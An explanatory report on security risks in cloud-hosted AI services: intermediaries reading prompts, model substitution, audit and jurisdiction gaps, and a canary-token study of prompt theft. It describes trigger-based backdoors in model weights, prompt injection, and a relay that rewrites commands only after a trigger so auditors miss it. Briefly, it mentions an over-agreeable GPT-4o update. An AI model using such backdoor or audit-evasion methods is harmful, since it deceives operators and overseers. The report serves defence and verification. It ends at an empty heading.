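# Supply chain, insider and backdoor risks in cloud-hosted AI, and how a hosted service can be verified

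## The layers and parties behind a cloud-hosted AI service

A cloud-hosted AI service runs a model on computers that belong to someone other than the organisation responsible for the service. Most users of large language models, which write text and code on request, access them this way. Few organisations have the processors, data and engineers to run such a model themselves, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on these services.

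The *operator* is the organisation answerable for the service, such as a hospital with a chatbot for patients or a start-up that has its own model but no data centre. Its *hosts* are the companies that run the machines or the model-serving software. The operator and hosts in turn depend on chip makers, authors of free software packages, and publishers of datasets and model files. Everything from outside that the service depends on makes up its *supply chain*, and the operator sees very little of it. Any of these parties, or an intruder who has broken into one, could copy the data that passes through, change the answers or leave a hidden way back in.

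The *weights* of a model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it does. *Training* sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a huge body of examples. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training that uses fewer examples to suit a working model to a task or a policy. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, which takes a prompt and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An *API*, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Most customers use the service only through its API.

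The model runs on an ordinary computer. *Firmware* is software stored inside the computer's components, such as the processor board or the network card, that starts and controls them before the operating system loads. A *hypervisor* is a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines so that different customers can each rent a share.

### One request, from the application to the data centre

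Take a software company whose programmers use a coding assistant. One of them asks it to repair a program that no longer builds.

The company's own application assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the programmer's question, some source files and the output of earlier commands. The operator can read and change everything at this layer. But if the assistant has fetched a web page or file that an outsider wrote, the prompt also contains that outsider's words.

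The application then sends the prompt to an *aggregator*, a company that passes requests on to many model hosts through one interface. OpenRouter, for example, advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 providers and selects a provider by price, speed or quality (Rašić, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, 2026). The aggregator ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Between the two sessions, the aggregator holds the prompt, the answer and any passwords or keys in them as plain text, and can read or rewrite them. The operator cannot tell whether the answer it receives is the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

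According to its documentation, the aggregator OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers by default. It does screen requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through, sort a small sample of prompts into categories, and keep metadata such as token counts and response times. The screening also covers requests under *zero data retention* (ZDR), a host's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing. A host can therefore keep a ZDR promise while its software reads every request.

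A request may pass through more than one relay. Requests sent to an aggregator go through several layers of providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed API responses, lists other components that can sit on the route, including logging tools and middleware that adds default settings or policy text to the prompt.

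The next layer is the *inference provider*, a host that runs models and sells their answers through an API. Its serving software needs the prompt in plain text, so the provider can read the request, add to it or log it. It can also run a cheaper model under the name of the one it promised (*model substitution*). OpenRouter tells its customers that each provider has its own rules on logging and retention. The operator can read these rules but can't see whether the provider follows them. Providers sometimes don't; Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported three breached providers and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings. The operator receives text, a response time, a bill and sometimes the probabilities of individual tokens. Zhou and colleagues call the interface "the customer's only window" on what the provider served and charged for.

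The inference provider may rent its machines from a GPU cloud, a company that rents out servers with graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation. To produce an answer, the chip needs the prompt and the weights in usable form at the same time. On an ordinary rented server, the cloud's administrators control the hypervisor, and through it they can read or alter the memory that holds both. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own administrator, is meant to prevent this. *Remote attestation*, a report signed by the hardware, lets someone elsewhere check which software the machine loaded. Without these, the cloud's customer has to rely on the cloud's own assurances. Our software company, two contracts away, may not know which cloud is involved.

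The last layer is the data centre, which includes the building and its power, cooling and cabling, and sometimes has yet another owner. The operator sees nothing at this level, where technicians can do damage without a password by swapping a part, attaching a device or removing a disk. How much they can read depends on what the machine encrypts. Physical access also exposes side channels, indirect signals such as power consumption that can reveal to an attacker what a chip is processing. Xie and colleagues note that these can leak data even from a TEE.

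The answer then returns through every party that could read the question. This matters more for a coding assistant than for a chatbot, because the answer may contain a command that the programmer's machine will execute. Xie and colleagues point out that one altered command is enough to run an attacker's code on that machine.

### Five layers, five boundaries, six adversaries

Security researchers have mostly studied such dangers one at a time, each group with its own idea of who the attacker is. Work on manipulative prompts assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, and work on encrypted computation assumes a curious provider. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies against a single scheme, which starts from five layers:

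1. *Model supply and customisation*: training data, base models, fine-tuning, and the adapters (small add-on sets of weights) that a provider makes for a customer.
2. *Inference runtime*: the serving engine, which processes requests from different customers together in batches and reuses stored work when prompts begin alike.
3. *Interface and metering*: the gateway that checks who is calling, enforces limits and counts tokens for the bill.
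4. *Context assembly*: the application logic that builds the prompt and may run tools in a loop.
5. *Output and downstream use*: answers on a screen, actions by tools, and text that leaves the system.

In the usual arrangement the provider operates the first three layers and the business that builds the application operates context assembly.

A cloud-hosted AI service has five trust boundaries between parties who have no particular reason to trust one another. The first is between the client and the interface that receives prompts and returns answers. The second is between tenants, the customers whose requests share a machine and can affect one another's response times. The third is within the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content. Current models have no mechanism to enforce this boundary because all three arrive as tokens in one sequence.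 The fourth is between the customer, who hands over data, and the provider, which makes claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. The fifth is the supply-chain boundary between the provider and its suppliers of data, model files and software libraries.

Six classes of adversary cross these boundaries. Zhou and colleagues do not rank them by strength, and one party can belong to several classes.

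| Adversary | Access | Boundary crossed | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends prompts and reads answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Client and interface; within the prompt | Extract the model or its data, obtain prohibited output, exhaust resources |
| Customisation user | Uploads fine-tuning data through the API | Client and interface | Remove safety training, implant a behaviour |
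| Content injector | Controls web pages, documents, e-mails or tool responses that enter the prompt | Within the prompt | Hijack the task, send private context elsewhere, corrupt answers |
| Side-channel observer | Times responses on a shared machine, or watches encrypted traffic | Between tenants; client and interface | Infer other people's prompts or answers |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees all prompts, outputs and serving settings | Customer and provider | Read customer data, substitute models, misreport usage |
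| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files, adapters or the code that loads them | Supply chain | Put a backdoor in the model, compromise the host |

The "provider or intermediary" class covers three cases. A company may cheat as a matter of policy. An *insider*, a person or program with legitimate access, may misuse that access against the company's wishes, or an intruder may take over the insider's access. The operator faces much the same risk in each case, but a contract binds only the company.

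Researchers have studied the last two classes unevenly. Twenty of the 50 defences in the review protect against a dishonest or curious provider, but only 6 of the 70 studies that attack or measure services include one. The supply-chain attacker appears in five studies, and none of the defences address it. The review leaves out general cloud and hardware security, so it may miss work on safer software packages or chips, but its figures suggest that few people have tested how well such protections work in an AI service.

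Because of the same exclusion, none of the scheme's five layers is the GPU cloud or the data centre, so it can't be used to follow a request all the way to the hardware. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), fills this gap. Two of its five layers are hardware, which includes firmware, and compute infrastructure, which includes virtual machines and rented servers. The white paper is weaker on dishonest providers, which Zhou and colleagues treat precisely, so the two are best read together.

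### Two kinds of operator

How much of this an operator can check depends first of all on whether it has the weights.

A model developer that rents machines has trained or fine-tuned the model and keeps a master copy. It chooses the serving software, reads the logs of its own virtual machines, and can run the same prompt on a machine it trusts and compare the results. However, it cannot see the hypervisor or firmware beneath the virtual machine. It also has the most to lose if those layers are compromised, because a full copy of the model's weights, its main asset, sits in the memory of someone else's computer, and it cannot recall the weights once they are stolen.

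A business that calls a model through an API has a contract, a key and the model's answers, but it doesn't have the weights or server logs. Its prompts, its customers' data and the reliability of the answers are at risk. If the developer has published the model's weights, the business can obtain a reference copy and test the API's answers against it. Zhou and colleagues note that for a closed model, the business can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. Their review also lists ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against a provider, but a customer can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation.

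Many companies are both providers and customers. A start-up that fine-tunes a published model on a rented server is a provider to its own clients and a customer of its cloud, and it may well call another company's API for part of the job. Few companies seem to fully understand what they depend on. In the workshop behind the Plexal and GCSCC paper, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The paper's survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is only illustrative.

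### Three kinds of backdoor and three kinds of harm

A *backdoor* is a hidden function that benefits whoever knows how to use it. In a hosted AI service it can sit in the hardware, the software or the model weights, and where it sits determines who has any chance of finding it.

Hardware backdoors include altered circuits and, in the taxonomy of Plexal and GCSCC, altered firmware. They sit beneath the operating system, so wiping the disk and reinstalling all the software may not remove them. An API customer cannot inspect the hardware or firmware for backdoors, and a developer on a rented machine has little more ability to do so.

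A software backdoor is code in a package, an update or a serving program. The standard example is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a company whose software many governments and corporations used. Intruders put malicious code into an update, which gave them access to thousands of networks. Someone who has the code and knows where to look can at least inspect it.

A backdoor in the weights contains no code. An attacker who poisons the training data, or edits the numbers directly, can produce a model that behaves normally until it meets a particular input or condition, called the *trigger*. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one does not help if the publisher's copy was already compromised, as with the SolarWinds update. Some model files also carry ordinary program code that runs when a host loads them. Zhou and colleagues rightly class these separately from poisoned weights,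 since the malicious part is software that travels with the model.

Attacks can cause three kinds of harm. The first is theft of prompts, credentials, customer data or model weights. Theft leaves the service working as before, so the operator may learn of it only when someone uses what was taken. The second is altered behaviour, such as a substituted model, a slanted answer or a rewritten command. The third is lasting hidden access, which lets an attacker return after the operator has repaired the original fault.

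A backdoor of any of the three kinds can lead to more than one of these harms. Poisoned weights mostly alter behaviour, but Plexal and GCSCC point out that an attacker can also train a model to leak sensitive information. Theft and alteration need no backdoor when the host already has the plain text. One harm can also lead to others. In an attack that Xie and colleagues describe, a malicious relay changes a package name in an install command to a near-identical one. The programmer's machine then installs the attacker's package, which gives the attacker a durable foothold and a way to take whatever secrets the machine holds. The relay can also wait for a chosen keyword, tool or number of requests before it makes the change, so an auditor who sends a limited set of test prompts sees only correct answers.

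## Why contracts, audits and national laws leave gaps in what the operator can check

An operator that can't inspect its host's machines relies instead on a contract, an auditor's report and the laws that bind the host. These work best when one supplier in one country provides the whole service, but a hosted AI model often involves several suppliers and countries.

### Audit rights, data centres and logs

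A contract binds only the companies that signed it. The software company with the coding assistant has an agreement with its aggregator, but none with the inference provider or the GPU cloud behind it. If it negotiates a right to audit the aggregator, that right would extend to the GPU cloud only if every company in between wrote the same right into its own contract, and a small customer can rarely make them do so. Checking is harder still when the suppliers are in different countries, because a regulator generally has no power to inspect outside its own.

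Plexal and GCSCC call models sold through an API a "grey zone", in which the customer has little oversight of the training data, the model's behaviour or the underlying infrastructure. They also found a shortage of metrics and standards for judging such services. Of the small group of organisations in their workshop, 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems, which customers can do even when they can't inspect a supplier.

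Large cloud companies seldom let ordinary customers into their data centres, because thousands of customers may share a building and every visitor is a risk to the other customers. The companies admit their own staff, contractors and auditors, and give customers the auditors' reports. A customer who did visit could check the locks, cameras and rack labels, but not which model weights a server has loaded.

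Governments can sometimes negotiate more access. Microsoft gives ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, secure read-only access to selected source code, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), which records sworn testimony from Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS). But Microsoft selects the code, and reading it does not prove that a particular server runs it.

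Cloud companies usually divide security duties with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". For a rented server, the cloud company secures the building, the hardware and the hypervisor, and the customer secures the operating system, the accounts and the data. For a model behind an API, the host also secures the operating system, the serving software and the weights. The customer remains responsible for its API keys, the contents of its prompts and its use of the answers. This division assigns the work but gives neither side a way to check that the other has done it.

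It also leaves the customer responsible for noticing misuse of its account, which the customer can detect only from logs the host supplies. These logs typically record activity in the customer's own account, such as logins, API calls and changed settings. They leave out most activity in the layers beneath the account, including the host's administrative commands and firmware updates. Some hosts also provide a record of when their own staff accessed a customer's data, but they write that record themselves.

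### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, hackers began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, wrote the fullest public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government.

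When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could issue their own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed its removal. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes as well. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

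The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that analysed a log of every access to a mailbox. On 15 June 2023 the team noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By then the hackers had been inside some mailboxes for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

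The log came only with a "premium" auditing product, which the State Department had bought as part of a more expensive licence. A customer on a cheaper plan would not have had the data to write the same rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logs by default and at no extra charge. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft, in its reply, promised "even more robust sensors and logs".

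Microsoft took ten days to discover that the hackers were using tokens signed with its key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had obtained the key, including that an insider had stolen it when Microsoft created it. Nine months later the company still did not know how or when the theft happened, and its customers were unaware of this. Microsoft had published a blog post about the root cause in September 2023. It acknowledged to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

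The hackers stole email, but hosted AI services also depend on identity systems and signing keys. The case shows that a customer's ability to detect an intrusion can depend heavily on what the host chooses to log. Better logs also have limits. The State Department detected the hackers because they opened mailboxes through the normal interface, which recorded each access. Someone who copied the same emails from the host's disks would probably have left no entry in that log.

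### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports leave out

A customer that asks a host for evidence of good security usually receives a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The host's managers describe their system and its controls. The accountant assesses those controls for security and, if the host wishes, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year.

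The accountant tests samples. If 400 people left the company during the period, the accountant might check whether 25 of them lost their access on time. This is a sensible way to find a careless company, but it would probably miss one employee who kept a hidden account.

A host can also use the carve-out method, which leaves its subcontractors' controls out of the report. The report lists the services the host buys from others, and the auditor assumes that those suppliers' controls work. An inference provider can therefore show a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the GPU cloud it runs on. To check the whole chain, an operator has to collect a report from each company and compare the reports' dates and scopes, and it may not know who all the companies are.

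ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A certificate means an outside body has checked that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The company decides which part of its business the certificate covers. It also writes a statement of which of the standard's 93 controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Certification lasts three years, with smaller audits in between, and all of these audits rely on samples. Customers usually see the certificate and perhaps the statement, but not the auditor's detailed findings.

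Both are worth asking for because they give hosts a reason to fix ordinary failings such as missing backups and forgotten accounts. Neither normally involves checking that the weights on a server match those the customer paid for. The optional SOC 2 criteria on processing integrity come closest, but an auditor applies them to controls that the host has described, and a host is unlikely to list a control that would stop it from substituting a different model.

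Periodic reviews can also miss serious weaknesses in large, heavily audited companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the US government update FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services for federal use, and create a process for special reviews after especially serious incidents.

### Which governments can demand the data

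A host also has to obey governments, which may include those of countries other than the one where its server is located. Support staff may log in from another country, and the host's parent company may have its headquarters in a third.

The best-known example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities require a provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is outside the United States. A judge has to issue a warrant, which requires good reason to think the data contains evidence of a crime. Richard (2025) explained in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, that the law covers the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and can cover non-American companies that have American customers.

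Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US agencies to collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant, including data stored on servers abroad. The companies can publish only limited information about the requests they receive.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is worded more broadly than the two American laws, which are about obtaining data. Article 7 obliges citizens and companies to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services, and Article 10 lets those services work inside and outside the country. An earlier French Senate inquiry, which Richard cites, feared that the two articles together could lead Chinese companies to pass on foreigners' personal data. The duty to assist could in principle also cover changes to a service, though the inquiry's concern was with data.

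EU law, by contrast, restricts foreign governments' access to data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order to disclose personal data has effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take technical, organisational and legal measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU. US law could therefore require an American host with European customers to obey an order that EU law prohibits it from following.

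The rules on sending personal data to the United States have been unstable too. The European Commission twice declared that American protections were adequate, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled both decisions, in 2015 and 2020. In the second case, the court found that US intelligence collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had too few legal remedies. The replacement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, survived its first court challenge in September 2025. An operator can lawfully rely on it, but would have to change its arrangements quickly if a later challenge succeeded.

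French parliamentarians have pressed cloud companies on how they would handle such a conflict. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a Senate inquiry into public procurement. When a senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement, he said he could not, the news site PPC Land reported. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data that Microsoft holds through UGAP, the body that buys services for French schools and town halls.

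Microsoft argues that the risk is very small in practice. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that the company contests such requests in court and has never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority. She mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS's representative testified that his company had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, even in response to secret requests.

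The chair of the hearing, Philippe Latombe, did not see how a company could publish an exact count that included requests it must keep secret. Latombe had brought the failed challenge to the Data Privacy Framework, so he was not a neutral party. Google's representative said that the company could report FISA requests only as a broad range, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over data once they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said that it complies with judges' orders. The other two representatives avoided answering yes or no, which Chatelain took as a yes.

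American law can compel disclosure, although the companies' sworn evidence suggests that it has rarely done so for European customers. Operators can't check the evidence about secret requests, and a future government could make more of them. The risk for an AI service depends on how much data the host holds. Prompts to a coding assistant or a hospital chatbot can contain source code, passwords and medical details, and a host that doesn't store them has much less to hand over. This is one reason operators want zero data retention, but they can't easily verify a host's promise to provide it.

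### What a sovereign cloud changes

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" clouds, which promise to keep data, staff and control within one jurisdiction. The name covers quite different arrangements.

AWS launched its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. AWS told the Assemblée nationale that the service is physically and operationally separate from the rest of AWS, and that only European staff handle daily work such as data-centre access and technical support. The service should keep running even if Europe loses its connection to the rest of the world. This reduces the number of people abroad who could reach the data, and protects against a sudden cut-off. But the service still belongs to an American company, and the CLOUD Act covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries. AWS answers that the law can only require a company to hand over data it can technically access, and that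 its server hardware prevents its own staff from accessing customers' data.

Two French services also break the ownership link. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which runs on Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but has no shareholding or operational link to Microsoft and is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Both services are meant for customers that need SecNumCloud, a demanding ANSSI qualification that covers both technical security and protection from foreign laws. Google's representative accepted that his company could never qualify because it is American.

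S3NS received the qualification in December 2025, after five years of work. The qualification covers infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) but not finished software that customers use over the internet. An operator therefore has to check whether the AI service it wants is qualified. Richard cites an estimate by France's national audit office that SecNumCloud services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's unqualified ones.

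Microsoft and ANSSI disagree over whether encryption could do the same job more cheaply. Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale that it cannot hand over data when customers keep the encryption keys in their own vault, or when the work runs inside a TEE. ANSSI considers encryption inadequate, partly because most customers keep their keys in the cloud as well. Richard concluded from this that only a provider outside the reach of foreign law offers a serious guarantee.

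Microsoft has a good case for stored files, provided that the customer actually holds the keys. The case is harder to make for inference, because customer-held keys protect the prompt before and after processing, but protection during processing depends on the trusted execution environment (TEE).

A change of ownership also leaves most supply-chain risks in place. S3NS and Bleu depend on software from Google and Microsoft, so a compromised update could reach them from the United States. A backdoor in a model's weights works the same way wherever the model is hosted. A sovereign cloud also does not by itself let the customer confirm which model answered. Google's representative argued that giving up the world's best technology is the greater danger, which is a reasonable view for an operator that mainly fears crime rather than a foreign court.

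European governments disagree about how far to shield cloud services from foreign law. France wanted the EU's planned cloud certification scheme to include a top level for hosts beyond the reach of non-European law, and a 2023 working draft contained one. Germany initially supported the idea but later moved away from it, and American trade associations objected. The level has been missing from the drafts since April 2024.

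Moving to another host can take years once a service depends on the first. France's Health Data Hub, which makes health data available for research, began in 2019 on Microsoft's cloud. The government described this as a two-year temporary arrangement. Six years later the platform was still on Microsoft's cloud, and the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the summary of the procurement inquiry's findings, called the choice a clear error. The health ministry maintained that only Microsoft had met all its requirements. The inquiry concluded from internal documents that a French alternative had seemed secure enough but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. A group of French software companies told the Assemblée nationale that the platform chose a French host, Scaleway, in 2026.

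### A model's name does not fix what is running

Even if the host is honest, the auditor is competent and no foreign government is interested, the auditor's finding still has to apply to the system the operator uses. For hosted AI, this is often impossible to establish. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the problem.

An auditor of ordinary software can record the program's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Anyone can later hash their own copy to check whether it is the version that was audited. An auditor of a hosted model usually has only a name, such as "GPT-4o", and the provider can change the weights, standing instructions, safety filters, serving software or hardware behind that name at any time.

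Ristea and Mavroudis express this with a function *r*, which takes a name, or identifier, *i* and returns the configuration *s* it leads to. They call the identifier stable over a context *C*, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every observation *c* in *C*. A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier leads to an actual configuration and remains stable wherever people intend to rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise.

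The claim that "model X refuses dangerous requests" thus means both that some configuration refused them and that people who use model X now are getting that configuration. The first part can be true even when nobody can establish the second.

This has already caused confusion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still held. In late December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's model, Grok, could produce sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States took action, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

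An auditor who tests a model before its release has the same difficulty. Once the model is public, the auditor can't confirm from its name that it is the one that passed. The auditor can either repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every later use as possibly uncertified. Test results from one host also may not apply to another, because a company that hosts a published model may have compressed it to save money or removed its safeguards, and will probably sell it under the original name.

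Many customers try to avoid this by choosing a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which OpenAI documents as fixed. OpenAI also used to recommend that developers watch the system fingerprint, a code in each response that identifies the configuration behind it. To test whether this code stays the same, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions, between March and May 2026. They always sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account, so any change in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

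The code changed often. The most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. No code appeared in more than 18.8% of any name's responses. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

The experiment suggests that a customer can't use the code to tell whether a tested system is still in place, because a real change of weights would be hard to pick out among so many harmless changes in the code. It doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing its models. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and the same weights might produce a new code when a request lands on a different type of server. The codes were not random, however. OpenAI says it routes requests for the undated name "gpt-4o" to the August 2024 version, and "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with that version. Two other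 dated versions shared no codes with any other name.

None of this requires bad faith, since providers change their systems for maintenance, safety and cost. But a dishonest provider that knew which questions an auditor was likely to ask could tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers use trusted hardware to prove what they are running, and that outsiders repeatedly test the model's behaviour, keeping some of the questions secret.

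### What current rules require hosts to show

Several laws now require companies to test, document or report on their AI systems, but most of the resulting evidence goes to regulators, or to the public in general terms. In the table, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties that bear on hosting |
|---|---|---|
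| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, through their contracts with technology suppliers | Rights to access, inspect and audit suppliers of critical or important functions |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to poisoned data and models, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity |
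| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
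| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 |

DORA gives customers the strongest inspection rights. A bank that uses a hosted model for a critical function must have a contract that lets it, its chosen auditor and its supervisor inspect the supplier. Supervisors can also directly oversee the technology companies the financial sector depends on most. But the law covers only finance, so a hospital or a software company has no equivalent right unless it can negotiate one.

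The American measures focus on the companies that develop frontier models. They generally don't cover an inference provider that only hosts someone else's published model, even though it could substitute a different model or log every prompt. The outside auditors under the Illinois law and the White House accord may well improve developers' safety practices, but a finding about a developer's model doesn't show that a particular host is serving that model.

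Both the AI Act and SB 53 depend to some extent on companies announcing their changes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the AI Act assumes an audit stays informative until someone declares a change to the system, and that SB 53 requires companies to disclose a "substantial modification". Small, frequent changes may never count as substantial, and outsiders cannot reliably detect undeclared ones.

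Zhou and colleagues looked for this gap systematically by comparing seven groups of standards and regulations with the security goals of a hosted AI service. One of these goals, which they call service integrity, is that the customer gets the model it contracted for and an accurate bill. The groups included the AI Act, China's rules for generative AI, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the international standard for managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001), and three catalogues of security threats from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance.

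None of the seven frameworks obliges a host to let its customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is correct. Where the frameworks address service integrity, they mostly deal with malicious components. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, covers poisoned components that a developer might build into a system, and the OWASP list has a similar entry for supply chains. These provisions protect a provider from its suppliers but don't give customers any protection from the provider itself.

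The comparison leaves out DORA and the American state laws. Of these, DORA comes closest to filling the gap, because a bank could use its right of inspection to ask a host which weights it has loaded. The bank would still need a technical way to check the answer.

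## How prompts and credentials leak through chains of inference providers

A customer can test a host for leaks without access to its machines by putting a fake secret in a prompt, such as a password that appears nowhere else, and watching for attempts to use it. Security teams call such decoys *canary tokens* and have long left them in files and databases to catch intruders. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, led a team that used them to test AI services between July and November 2026.

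### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained decoys, including web links, hostnames, passwords and AWS access keys. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys were real, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action. Each decoy appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant that a person or a program had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, aggregator and privacy setting used for that request.

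That identifies the route but not always the company that leaked, because a prompt may pass through several hosts, some of them undisclosed. The team therefore mapped the routes using what Moore called "something like traceroute for AI inference", after the standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router that handled one wrapped the next router's error message inside its own, so the final message exposed the whole chain. Of the roughly two thousand routes Dragos mapped this way, several hundred passed through at least one unknown system.

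### Three break-ins

Attackers were stealing data from at least three inference providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest theft dated from mid-July.

In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests held a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent only once. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's system, but nobody has confirmed the cause. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting. Moore wrote that a privacy setting like this doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

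The same providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait. *OpenRouter drops three AI providers after Dragos catches prompt theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those requests too.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed the storage in each account, searched the AWS services where companies keep passwords, and tried to create new users, which would have let them return after the owner cancelled the stolen key. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets that Dragos had sent to two providers turned up almost immediately on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, but only to check that the keys still worked.

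They also tried to switch on the AI models that AWS offers and to create API keys for them. In "LLMjacking", criminals resell access to models running on a victim's account, and the victim gets the bill. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's security researchers had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. A cloud key in a prompt is therefore worth stealing even if the account behind it holds no data.

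### Resellers and link scanners

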